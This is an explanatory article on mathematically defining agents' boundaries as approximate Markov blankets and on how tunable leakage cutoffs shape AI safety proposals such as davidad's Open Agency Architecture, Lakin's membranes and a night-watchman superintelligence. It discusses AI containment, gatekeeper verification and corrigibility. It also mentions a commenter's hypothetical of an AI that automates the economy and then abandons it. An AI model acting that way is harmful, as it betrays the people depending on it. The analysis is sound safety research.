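# How tunable boundary definitions affect AI safety proposals based on respecting agents' boundaries

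## What is an agent's boundary, and how is it defined mathematically?

In AI safety research, a boundary (some writers prefer "membrane") is the part of the world that approximately separates the inside of a living system or agent from everything else, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. Several researchers have proposed safety rules based on this idea. Some would require an AI system to leave people's boundaries and whatever lies inside them alone. Others would let it influence a person only through the boundary, for instance by speaking to them. Both kinds of rule need a definition of the boundary precise enough for a machine to apply. The proposed definitions are approximate because they allow some influence to bypass the boundary, and somebody has to choose how much. That choice helps determine where the boundary lies and therefore what the rule protects.

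Much of this work goes back to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, whose *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) gives six examples of boundaries: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In each case, some physical or cognitive layer separates a living system from its surroundings. Critch distinguishes boundaries from social norms and arbitrary constraints, and holds that a boundary's position is not "an entirely subjective judgement of the living system itself". Norms can form around a boundary, as when an employee who wants to hug the boss has to ask first.

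A boundary also differs from a preference. An outsider can only infer people's preferences from their behavior, but Critch thinks an outsider could often find a boundary by measuring how much information different parts of the world share. For the same reason, Critch regards respect for boundaries as less arbitrary than most norms. Still, a real boundary may not have a sharp location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes deserts, mountains and the reader's body among its examples of things whose edges are hard to trace.

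### Screening off

The mathematics starts from the idea that one variable can screen off another. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's definition, gives the example of someone shining a light at you, which activates your eyes, which then send signals to your brain. Learning that the light is on helps an observer predict what your brain will do next. But the eyes screen off the light from the brain, because an observer who already knows exactly what your eyes are registering can't improve the prediction by also learning about the light, provided the light affects your brain only through your eyes.

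Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, when

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z)

for all their values. Once Z is fixed, the joint probability of X and Y is just the product of their separate probabilities, and neither carries any news about the other.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes everything inside a system independent of everything outside it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that Pearl's blanket for a variable is the smallest set that makes it independent of all the others in the diagram. The set contains the variable's direct causes, its direct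 effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group is needed because two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. For example, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

Pearl treated a blanket as a property of a model, used to simplify calculations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers have since treated blankets as real edges of organisms, as part of the free energy principle, a theory of how living systems persist. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the mathematics alone does not justify this, and that the conclusion rests mostly on further premises about the world. Their objection also matters for Critch, who wants boundaries that exist in the world and not only in a diagram. Calculating that a certain set of variables screens a person off from their surroundings does not by itself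 establish that this set is where the person ends.

Conditional independence either holds or fails. To work with approximate boundaries one needs a measure of how badly it fails, and the usual one is conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) ]

The sum runs over all values of the three variables and becomes an integral when they are continuous. It gives the average amount of information that X and Y still provide about each other once Z is known. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. It also detects nonlinear dependence, which an ordinary correlation can miss, as Pearson (2026) notes in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*

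Suppose the person in front of the lamp is asleep, so their eyes register darkness whether the lamp is on or off. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off. It also gives off heat, and the sleeper stirs with probability 60% if it is on and 40% if it is off. Given the state of the eyes, the lamp and the stirring share about 0.03 bits of information. They would share one full bit if the sleeper always stirred when the lamp was on and never when it was off. If the heat affects the sleeper only through the skin, adding skin temperature to Z reduces the shared information to zero.

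### Critch's definition

Later in 2022, Critch used these tools to define the boundary of a living system. The definition starts with the whole world, which at each time step t is in a state Wₜ that includes every detail. A fixed rule gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current one. This makes the world a Markov chain, meaning that someone who knew the current state completely could not improve a forecast by studying the past.

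Critch then divides each world state into four parts.

- **V**, the viscera, is the inside of the system. For a person this includes the brain and the other organs.
- **A**, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the viscera mostly control. These are the system's actions, such as speech or the movement of a hand.
- **P**, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mostly controls. These are its perceptions, such as the pattern of light on the retina.
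- **E**, the environment, is everything else.

The four parts together make up the whole state, with no overlap. Both sides influence some features of a boundary, and Critch has suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors, to decide whether those features belong to A or to P.

The parts need not be regions of space, which helps with agents that move. Commenters on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* discussed the example of a grasshopper. If the variables are fixed points in space, a quite different set of them makes up the grasshopper's edge each time it jumps. One reader of Abram Demski's post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, whose thesis Demski has since dropped, thought Critch's formalism allows for this. On this reading, Critch derives the boundary from the state of the world, so the physical variables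 involved can change as the state does.

In an ideal system, influence follows only certain routes from one step to the next. The environment acts on the passive boundary but never directly on the viscera or the active boundary. The viscera act on the active boundary but never directly on the passive boundary or the environment. Critch has one measure for each kind of breach. Infiltration is inward leakage:

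Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Suppose an observer knows everything about a person's inside and boundary at time t, which is the part after the vertical bar, and wants to predict that person's inside and actions one step later, Vₜ₊₁ and Aₜ₊₁. The conditional mutual information is the improvement in the prediction, on average, if the observer also learns the state of the surroundings, Eₜ. An improvement of zero means that the surroundings had no influence except through what the person was already perceiving. Exfiltration is the mirror image, the extent to which the viscera now help to predict the environment and the passive boundary one step later when the observer already knows everything outside the viscera:

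Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Agg stands for some way of combining the values at all the time steps into one number. Critch mentions the average, a discounted average (in which later steps count for less) and the maximum, and does not choose between them. They can give very different results. If a boundary leaks one bit at one step out of a thousand and nothing at the others, the maximum is one bit and the average is 0.001 bits. With a discount of 1% per step, the same leak contributes about 0.01 bits if it comes at the first step and less than 0.0001 bits if it comes 500 steps later. The choice matters for a safety rule because many of the worst things that can happen to a person happen once and quickly.

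How leakproof a boundary looks also depends on φ, the probability distribution over histories of the world. Skin looks much closer to leakproof across histories in which nobody meets a virus. The length of a time step has a similar effect, though Critch left it open and did not think it crucial. Suppose someone is about to switch on a lamp. If a step lasts a millisecond, the light reaches the eyes some steps before the brain responds, so the influence passes through P and does not count as infiltration. If a step lasts a second, the eyes and brain both respond within it. The surroundings at the start of the step then predict the brain's state at the end better than the eyes alone could, so ordinary seeing counts as infiltration.

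Critch also requires a living system's boundary and viscera to carry out, together, a decision-making process that keeps the system going as a system of this kind. He represents this process by a decision rule, a function that takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. Because the environment is not an input, no decision rule can describe the system perfectly unless infiltration is zero. Infiltration roughly measures how much a system's surroundings determine what it does without going through its perceptions, which is why a safety researcher might care about it. For example, a drug slipped into someone's drink and an argument may lead them to the same action, but only the argument works through what they perceive.

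Critch calls the resulting object an "approximate directed Markov blanket" for short. It is "directed" because it has separate channels for influence going in (P) and going out (A).

### Why real boundaries leak

Nothing made of ordinary matter can have zero infiltration. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* mentions airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they can't control or prevent, and brain waves, which spread into the space around the head. People do try to limit such leaks. Most would take better immunity if it were easy to get, and people who suspect that others can predict their every move often try to become less predictable.

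Even in a simple, fully known system, a boundary can leak a good deal of information. Pearson simulated a chemical reaction that produces small spots, which grow, divide, compete and die somewhat as cells do, and tested how well each spot's edge screened its core from a ring just outside it. Core and ring shared 0.075 nats of information before conditioning on the edge. Conditioning on the chemical concentrations at the edge reduced this by only about a fifth, to 0.061 nats. Conditioning instead on the flow of chemicals across the edge raised it to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so learning it links inside and outside, just as learning that the lawn is wet links the rain to the sprinkler. The core and ring figures are averages over many points, so a finer division might do better. But the two edge variables were the natural ones to try, and neither came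 close to separating core from ring. Pearson also cites mathematical work by Aguilera and colleagues on weakly coupled linear systems, in which exact blankets were the exception.

Even a perfect skin can appear to leak, because many writers measure a boundary at a single instant, by how much information V and E share once A and P are known at that instant. By that measure, memory counts as leakage. Somebody lying in the dark may know that the car keys are in the kitchen drawer. Nothing on their retina or skin shows where the keys are, yet their brain holds information about the kitchen. Communication has the same effect in the other direction, because a friend who heard a secret yesterday still knows something about the inside of the person who told it, whatever that person's face shows today. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue for this reason in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that inside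 and outside are rarely independent given only the present state of the senses and actions. Under mild assumptions, they are independent given the whole history of sensing and acting. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) likewise states the condition in terms of the boundary's entire path through time.

*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats separation as a matter of degree and concludes that where it is complete, the inside can infer nothing about the outside. That seems too strong. *Information mechanics* (2026) derives a limit for cases where the outside affects the inside only through observations: the inside can hold no more information about outside causes than the observations carried. But it can hold that much. An inside that is perfectly separated at a given instant could still hold whatever information about the outside its boundary carries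 at that instant. It could not retain any other information about its surroundings, so an agent that learns and remembers must have a leaky boundary by the single-instant measure.

Critch's infiltration avoids this problem because the observer already knows the present viscera, including memories. A person can learn through their senses for a lifetime without adding to infiltration, as long as the time steps are short. Learning is therefore why the single-instant measure cannot be zero, while infiltration stays above zero because of other influences, such as viruses, heat and radiation.

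Living things also open their boundaries on purpose, and one commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* wrote that boundaries "typically need holes in order to be useful." Critch describes two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that open up to exchange DNA. Material crosses both membranes, but each cell's own decision rule led it to open, and Critch does not count the exchange as a violation.

For these reasons, Critch asks only that infiltration and exfiltration be low. Another reader of *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* doubted that "Markov blanket" was the right name, since Critch wants approximate information boundaries rather than perfect independence. Critch doesn't say how low infiltration and exfiltration must be, or how to decide. In the case of the sleeper and the lamp, someone who tolerated 0.05 bits could treat the eyes as the whole passive boundary, but someone who tolerated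 only 0.01 bits would have to include the skin.

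## Which safety proposals rely on boundaries, and what does each need a boundary to be?

The most ambitious plan to rely on boundaries comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) sketches a way to use very capable AI systems without having to trust them. People and AI tools would first build a mathematical model of the world that human experts could understand. They would then write down what must not happen, in the language of that model. An AI system would search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions). Nobody would deploy the policy until a formal checker had proved limits on how badly it could do in the model.

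Such a proof is only as good as its list of things that must not happen. davidad relies on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions) rather than trying to list everything people value. According to the hypothesis, a trajectory, which is one possible course of events in the model, has a set of measurable features that people can understand, and if all of them are "near 0", humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe. Bringing the features to 0 must also be feasible with technology within the reach of science.

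Davidad's optimism about this came largely from work on boundaries by Critch and Scott Garrabrant. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, reports that he wanted to express most of the prohibitions as violations of Markov blankets. It also gives his analogy for why a short list might be enough. If the sound stays below 80 decibels, you can be confident that your hearing is safe without understanding anything about music.

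Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes a comment in which davidad named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favorite goal for an AI system. He thought it much less ambitious than teaching the system human values, and less unnatural than corrigibility, the system's willingness to accept correction.

The plan would protect people from violence and pandemics, but Kolly and Segerie quote davidad as saying that it probably could not stop people dying of cancer, "because cancer takes place inside the Markov Blanket", and intervening there would conflict with preserving the boundary. This distinction between causes of death inside and outside the boundary assumes that the boundary runs roughly along the surface of the body. If the boundary enclosed only the brain and nerves, a liver tumor would be outside it. If each cell had its own protected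 boundary, a spreading tumor would violate many of them.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with the researcher Chris Lakin, davidad said his ultimate goal was to formalize injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, at its most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation. He agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that somebody would have to specify other things separately, such as clean water and clean air. He also acknowledged that people may consent to having a boundary crossed, as a patient does in surgery, and hoped that Critch's unfinished idea of "boundary protocols" would deal with such cases.

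The dialogue also bears on who has to find the boundary. In August 2023 davidad had written of plans that avoid violating "the natural boundaries of humans", which suggests that the boundaries already exist for a machine to discover. In the dialogue he expected people to help decide which entities the world model contains, and thought that identifying the ones with boundaries might be a layer of interpretation on top of the model. This is a weaker requirement because the boundary no longer has to emerge from the data unaided, but the people who approve the model still have to choose one.

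### What counts as a violation

Lakin gives the most direct definition, writing in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* that infiltration of information across an agent's Markov blanket "measures membrane piercing", and that low infiltration indicates that no piercing has occurred. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) repeats the definition and likens a membrane to physical distance, since both can shield an agent from threats. A bacterium survives only if its membrane does, and Lakin thinks something similar holds for a nation's borders and for a mind's ability to keep out manipulation. The definition covers only bare minimum safety, so a person whose membrane is intact need not be happy or well off.

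Lakin wants a way to respect agents without first learning their preferences, so outsiders must be able to find the boundary. Lakin also allows that people might "specify or agree on" a minimal membrane for each being they value. If they did, the boundary would be partly a convention, and low infiltration would show only that nobody had breached the agreed line.

When a reader of Lakin's post asked whether various acts would count as piercing, davidad replied with his own definition. It uses a simplified model of a person in which the world affects the inside only through perception. An act pierces the boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse than they would otherwise have been, relative to the best model that uses the same variables but lets influence bypass the boundary. When the simplified model is the best of its kind and error is measured in the usual logarithmic way, the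 average gap between the two models is exactly Critch's infiltration.

By davidad's account, this leaves out some serious harms. He thought that distracting someone by talking is probably not a violation, though making a sound loud enough to cause damage would be. He said withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not one, because an omission has no counterfactual impact. Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body is "almost surely not" one either, so he thought an AI system would also need positive goals such as providing food and water.

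In davidad's view, enclosing a person's house in concrete while they are inside is probably a violation, because a model of ordinary human movement assumes that people can walk out into the street. Critch's measure may not count it as one, because the person can see and touch the concrete, so it affects them through perception and need not cause any infiltration. Under davidad's definition, it counts because the person's situation has left the normal range, which he calls the "operating conditions" of the boundary. Somebody therefore has to decide what is normal as well as where the boundary lies.

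Advertising was the hardest case for him. He answered "maybe" and called it a weak point of the concept, because even familiar advertising can be "pretty bad" and a superhuman persuader could do worse using only the usual channels. One remedy he suggested was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

Readers found other harms that cross no boundary. One commenter on Lakin's compilation imagined an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Another, on the post about safety, pointed out that you can hurt someone by secretly creating and tormenting minds they would care about. Both cases are consistent with davidad's and Lakin's view that boundaries cover only part of safety. A third commenter raised the harder problem that a narrow membrane leaves easy ways to destroy the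 person inside it, but if "my membrane is my entire state", other people will have to pierce it all the time.

### Corrigibility, containment and side effects

Critch hoped to use boundaries to restate several existing AI safety problems, the first of which is corrigibility. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) describes a corrigible AI system as one that opens its own boundary so that people can shut it down or rewrite its code. The system must also respect the boundary around people's thinking about whether to correct it, which means not interfering "too much" with their perceptions, actions or thoughts.

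In containment, or "boxing", engineers try to confine an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a few channels. Critch advises defining the box by the flow of information rather than by people's preference that the system stay inside, because different observers can often find the same boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information". This is an advantage, but two observers will get the same answer only if they use the same variables, time step and probabilities, and agree on how many bits are too many.

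A third problem is impact regularization, or how to penalize an AI system for side effects. Critch proposes that an AI system has usually done "too much" when it violates the boundary of a living system or of something that supports life. Examples include encroaching on a person's privacy, moving money out of a company's account without permission, and destroying a park to build a road. This gives the penalty something definite to measure, and it relies on much more than bodily boundaries such as skin. Law and bookkeeping mostly define the boundary of a company's account, although Critch thinks a Markov blanket can describe it too.

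He also treats damage to people's understanding as a boundary violation. People make decisions with a simplified picture of the world. Write Abstr(w) for the simplified version of a world state w, T for the rule by which the world actually changes, and T′ for the way people predict that it will change. The picture is useful when

T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w))

In words, predicting from the simplified picture gives about the same result as letting the world run and then simplifying. If an AI system makes the two results no longer approximately match, people can no longer choose actions for the effects they want. davidad similarly defines piercing in terms of a simplified model that has stopped working. Critch does not say how much the two results may differ before ≈ no longer holds.

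Critch accepts small boundary crossings. In his example, an electrician repairing your wiring overhears you talking to your mother about a television series and joins in with a joke. That goes beyond the job, but you would laugh and not complain to the company. You would feel very differently if the electrician rigged your thermostat to send your mother messages from your email account, even if the messages were about wire cutters.

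Critch also does not need each agent to have a single boundary that serves every purpose. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a thought experiment in decision theory, two people reason so similarly that they are certain to make the same choice. No Markov blanket separates them with respect to that choice, so Critch would treat them as a single organism when analyzing the choice. They would presumably still need separate protection from an AI system that might poison one of them.

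### What became of the proposals

Soon afterwards davidad joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding agency, to direct a program called Safeguarded AI. His original thesis for the program, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another one within "agreed-upon guardrails". The gatekeeper would have to prove that the other system met its specification, such as an upper bound on the probability that its actions have significantly unsafe consequences. He added a note to his 2022 draft saying that this thesis had made it largely outdated.

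ARIA has since dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research from the program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA therefore expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without that research. The £59 million program now concentrates on tools for mathematical verification and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann directs it, and davidad has become a technical advisor.

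Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, does not use Markov blankets or the boundaries of agents. One of its example specifications is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Ammann says that such specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk, and wants the people affected to have a say in them. The thesis keeps the numerical limit from the earlier plan but drops the boundary, and somebody now has to choose the limit in public.

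davidad's own views have moved further. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from 2026, report that he no longer expects the world to coordinate on making everyone use AI safely, as the Open Agency Architecture assumed. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he argued that frontier language models have come to grasp what it means to be good, and do more than mirror human values. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis was a way to manage without AI systems of that kind. If he is right about the models, much of his original reason for formalizing boundaries disappears.

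A more recent proposal uses boundaries that people already recognize, such as national borders. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) suggests that leading powers build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping the peace. It would stop countries from invading one another, prevent large-scale bioterrorism, and block rival superintelligences that might overpower it. National police would still handle individual murders. Neyman did not derive the idea from Critch's work, and learned only after writing the proposal that davidad and the researcher Eric Drexler had considered something very similar in 2022.

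The night watchman would need to know where national borders run, and Critch counts a national border as a boundary. But Neyman would settle the system's duties by negotiation. Before building it, the major powers would sign a compromise, which might exempt Chinese military action against Taiwan if China would not join otherwise. A panel of people or AI systems could resolve later ambiguities. Measuring information flow would not help much with Taiwan, because the parties disagree about who is entitled to control the island. One commenter objected that "initiating violence" is just as hard to define, and asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people.

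### How near is "near 0"?

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis leaves out a number. Let τ be a trajectory and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the features that measure violations. The hypothesis then has the form:

if fᵢ(τ) ≤ δ for every i, existential safety is highly probable

Here δ is the largest violation that still counts as "near 0". davidad gives no value for it, and Lakin gives none for "low". If the features measure infiltration, δ cannot be zero, because every real boundary leaks. In a footnote davidad suggests that, for an initial period, only the difference made by the AI system's own actions should count. Viruses and heat that would have reached people anyway would then not count. But a system that runs a power station or switches on a lamp adds some heat, so δ still has to be above zero.

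This number is separate from the cutoff ε, which limits the leakage allowed when someone chooses the boundary. Both affect whether something counts as a violation. In the previous section's example, 0.03 bits leak past the sleeper's closed eyes. Suppose that the stirring comes one time step after the lamp goes on or stays off. If ε is loose enough to leave the skin out of the boundary, the lamp's heat counts as infiltration, which is a violation if δ is 0.01 bits and acceptable if δ is 0.05. If ε is strict enough to include the skin, the heat arrives through perception, and there is no violation whatever δ is.

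A serious danger can also amount to very few bits of infiltration. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone's surroundings contain an undetectable poison. If it is there, it will certainly kill them at the next step, and nothing else would. The poison contributes only about 0.011 bits, less than half as much as the lamp, because an average over all cases gives little weight to a rare one. Any δ that lets the lamp warm the sleeper would also allow the poison. davidad's definition does better because it is applied to what happens when the AI system acts. If the system administers the poison, a model that gave death a one-in-a-thousand chance is wrong by about ten bits.

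Everyday cases also need a numerical threshold. A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad asked which toxins, and how much of them, you could feed someone before violating their boundary, and mentioned the carbon dioxide in your breath and a little alcohol. The 80-decibel limit in davidad's analogy is useful because it gives an explicit threshold for sound.

The proposals also differ in how arbitrary a boundary can be. Neyman's proposal can work with an arbitrary border if all the major powers have agreed to it. Lakin's has less room for an arbitrary boundary, because low infiltration is supposed to be evidence about the person's safety whether or not anyone has negotiated the boundary.

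| Proposal | Must the boundary be unique? | Findable from outside? | Agreed between parties? | Is roughly right enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture | No, but the world model needs a definite version | Helpful, though people can write it in | Yes, by those who approve the model | Yes, if staying "near 0" still secures safety |
| Violation as infiltration | Yes, or one act can get opposite verdicts | Yes, without asking about preferences | Possibly, for a minimal membrane | Yes, once "low" has a value |
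| Corrigibility, containment and side effects | No, it can vary with the decision | Yes, by measuring shared information | No, but observers must measure in the same way | Yes, and small crossings are acceptable |
| Night-watchman superintelligence | Yes, one official line for each border | No | Yes, by the major powers | Not where the parties dispute the line |

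## How do a cutoff and a size penalty decide where the boundary lies?

Someone has to choose a tolerance for leakage because the boundary that leaks least isn't necessarily the right one. Anyone can reduce leakage by making the boundary bigger, and a boundary that leaks nothing may contain almost the whole world.

This follows from an identity called the chain rule, which Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, uses to study independence that holds only roughly. Let X be the inside and Z the present boundary. Divide the outside into one variable W and everything else, Y. Then

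I(X; Y, W | Z) = I(X; W | Z) + I(X; Y | W, Z)

The left-hand side is the present leakage, and the last term is the leakage after W has moved into the boundary. The move therefore lowers leakage by I(X; W | Z), the information W gives about the inside once the boundary is known. That amount is never negative, so the move can't raise leakage. Moving a variable from the inside into the boundary can't raise it either, because the formula is symmetric between inside and outside.

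In Pearson's chemical spots, conditioning on the flow across a spot's edge raised the information that the core and ring shared. This is not an exception, because Pearson had counted the flow as part of neither the core nor the ring. If the flow had been part of the outside from the start, the leakage would already have been at least as high as the raised value, and moving the flow into the boundary could not have increased it.

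In Critch's definition, every variable belongs to one of the four parts, so this complication can't arise. Moving part of the environment into the passive boundary never raises infiltration, and it doesn't change exfiltration, because the exfiltration formula always takes the passive boundary and the environment together. Neither measure therefore penalizes enlarging the boundary in this way.

### Two ways to leak nothing

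A trivial blanket leaks nothing because it has absorbed one side completely. One kind starts with a person's skin and senses and expands outward, adding variables from the air in the room, then the street, then the rest of the planet. Once it includes everything outside, the inside has nothing left to share information with. The other kind expands inward to include the organs and then the brain, until nothing remains inside.

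In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) present an algorithm that divides a simulated system into objects. They deliberately allow an object to have no internal elements, and they regard a rigid body as an example. An empty inside is therefore not always a mistake, but for a person it would leave the boundary with nothing to shield.

Critch's requirement that a living system make decisions helps when the viscera and active boundary are both empty, because the system then has nothing to decide. But it doesn't help when the passive boundary includes the rest of the world. The decision rule in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* takes the viscera and the whole boundary as inputs, so in that case some decision rule can describe the system perfectly.

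Pearl's requirement of minimality already excludes needless variables from exact blankets. Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper (2021), in *Causal Markov Boundaries*, call a minimal blanket a Markov boundary. The requirement works well when a small exact blanket exists, but a real organism's Markov boundary would have to include every variable that makes even a faint difference of its own to the inside.

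### The two usual remedies

The cutoff and the size penalty both give up some accuracy for a smaller boundary. L(B) is the leakage that remains when the boundary is the set of variables B, and |B| is the number of variables in B.

- **Cutoff:** choose the smallest B for which L(B) ≤ ε. If several boundaries of that size qualify, take the one that leaks least.
- **Size penalty:** choose the B that makes L(B) + λ|B| as small as possible.

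The cutoff ε is a limit on total leakage, in bits. The penalty λ is measured in bits per variable, so a variable is included only if it removes more than λ bits of leakage.

Machine learning has a similar problem called feature selection, which means choosing the measurements used to predict a target. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) describes the aim as finding the smallest set of measurements that preserves the most information about the target. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) treats some of these methods as approximate searches for a Markov blanket. One such method adds variables until every variable left out has a conditional mutual information with the target that is "≈ 0". In practice, someone has to decide which values count as approximately zero.

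### Five switches

A small example shows how the setting determines the boundary. Five switches stand outside a system, and each is set by an independent fair coin flip. The system contains five registers, or memory cells. Register i either copies switch i or stays blank. The probabilities of copying for registers 1 to 5 are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01.

A register that copies its switch reveals one full bit about it, and a blank register reveals nothing. On average, the first switch and its register therefore share 0.9 bits, the second pair 0.5, and so on. Since the pairs are independent, their contributions simply add up, and with no switch in the boundary the leakage is

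0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.66 bits

Adding the first switch to the boundary removes its 0.9 bits and leaves 0.76 bits. Adding the others in order leaves 0.26, 0.06, 0.01 and finally 0. If the switches are flipped afresh at every time step and the registers respond one step later, these figures also equal Critch's infiltration.

| Switches in the boundary | Leakage left (bits) | Cutoffs ε that give this boundary | Penalties λ that give it |
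|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.66 or more | 0.9 or more |
| First | 0.76 | 0.76 to just under 1.66 | 0.5 to just under 0.9 |
| First two | 0.26 | 0.26 to just under 0.76 | 0.2 to just under 0.5 |
| First three | 0.06 | 0.06 to just under 0.26 | 0.05 to just under 0.2 |
| First four | 0.01 | 0.01 to just under 0.06 | 0.01 to just under 0.05 |
| All five | 0 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

Cutoffs of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005 bits give boundaries of two, three, four and five switches. At 0.05 the tie-breaking rule matters, because the boundary could leave out either the fourth switch or the fifth. Leaving out the fifth leaks less. With a penalty, the boundary contains every switch worth more than λ.

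The physical system is the same in every row. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether the fourth switch is part of the boundary if one chooses 0.1 and the other chooses 0.05.

The example also assumes that the registers are the inside. Moving the first register into the boundary would remove the same 0.9 bits of leakage as moving the first switch, with the same increase in size. Leakage and size therefore can't determine whether the boundary should grow outward or inward, so somebody has to fix part of the inside first or find another reason to prefer one direction.

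### When variables overlap

When the switches are independent, the search is easy because you can rank them by strength and work down the list. In general, though, how much a variable adds depends on what the boundary already contains. The number of possible boundaries also grows quickly, from 32 with five switches to about 4 × 10³¹ with 105. Beck and Ramstead note that finding Markov blankets is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

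Practical methods often consider one variable at a time, so they can miss a leak. Suppose a register records whether two switches match. Knowing both switches is enough to determine the register, but knowing only one gives no information about it. A search that starts with an empty boundary and adds only variables that are informative by themselves will stop immediately, leaving a leak of one bit.

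Overlapping variables can also leave the boundary undetermined after someone has chosen the setting. Suppose the inside is a single fair coin flip, and two gauges outside display the result, each independently wrong 1% of the time. Together they share about 0.98 bits with the inside. Once either gauge is in the boundary, the other adds only about 0.06 bits. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore requires only one gauge, but the two are equally good, so either could be in the boundary even after the tie-breaking rule is applied. A penalty of 0.1 has the same result.

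In the exact theory, the boundary is unique and includes both gauges. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, the Markov boundary is unique whenever the distribution has the intersection property. For the gauges, this property would mean that if each gauge were useless to someone who had read the other, both together would be useless too. Kenig proves that this inference has no approximate version. Each gauge can be almost useless once you know the other, while the pair remains highly informative. A boundary that is unique in the exact theory may therefore not be unique once people tolerate some leakage.

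### How the remedies differ

In a fixed situation, the cutoff and the size penalty are closely related. If the cutoff is set to the leakage of a boundary chosen using the penalty, no smaller boundary can meet it. A smaller boundary that did would have had a lower sum of leakage and size penalty, so it would have been chosen instead. The two methods differ when the surroundings change.

If we add 100 distant switches to the example, each sharing 0.0005 bits with its own register inside, they contribute 0.05 bits of leakage in total. Leakage with the first three switches in the boundary is now 0.11 bits, which exceeds a cutoff of 0.1, so another switch has to join. Adding either the fourth or the fifth would meet the cutoff, but the fourth goes in because it leaves less leakage (0.06 bits against 0.10). The fourth switch is now part of the boundary because of faint influences elsewhere, even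 though neither it nor its register has changed.

With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the boundary does not change. The fourth switch still adds only 0.05 bits, so it stays outside, as do all the distant switches.

The penalty has this apparent advantage only because it doesn't limit the total number of bits that get through. With 10,000 distant switches instead of 100, the penalty still selects three switches but now lets 5.06 bits through. The cutoff still lets through at most 0.1 bits, but only by including all five nearby switches and 9,800 of the distant ones. The distant switches are all alike, so the rule doesn't determine which 200 to leave out. Many weak influences can therefore make the boundary very large under a cutoff, while a penalty can leave them all outside, however much they add up to.

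The penalty's effect also depends on how someone divides the world into variables. If an engineer records the original 100 distant switches as a single variable, it is worth 0.05 bits, so a penalty of 0.01 leaves it in the boundary. If the engineer records them separately, the same penalty excludes them all. Similarly, describing a patch of skin with a thousand temperatures instead of one could change whether the penalty excludes it.

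### When the setting matters

When the strong channels share far more information than the weak ones, almost any reasonable setting draws the same boundary. Suppose the five switches share 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.001 and 0.0005 bits with their registers. Every cutoff from 0.0015 to just under 0.7015 then selects the first three, and so does every penalty from 0.001 to just under 0.7. People could disagree about the setting by a factor of several hundred and still draw the same boundary.

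A smooth decline has no such gap, so no point in it is a more natural place to stop than its neighbors. In a long series of switches where each shares half as many bits as the one before, making the cutoff ten times stricter adds three or four switches. If each shares 90% as many, the same change adds about 22.

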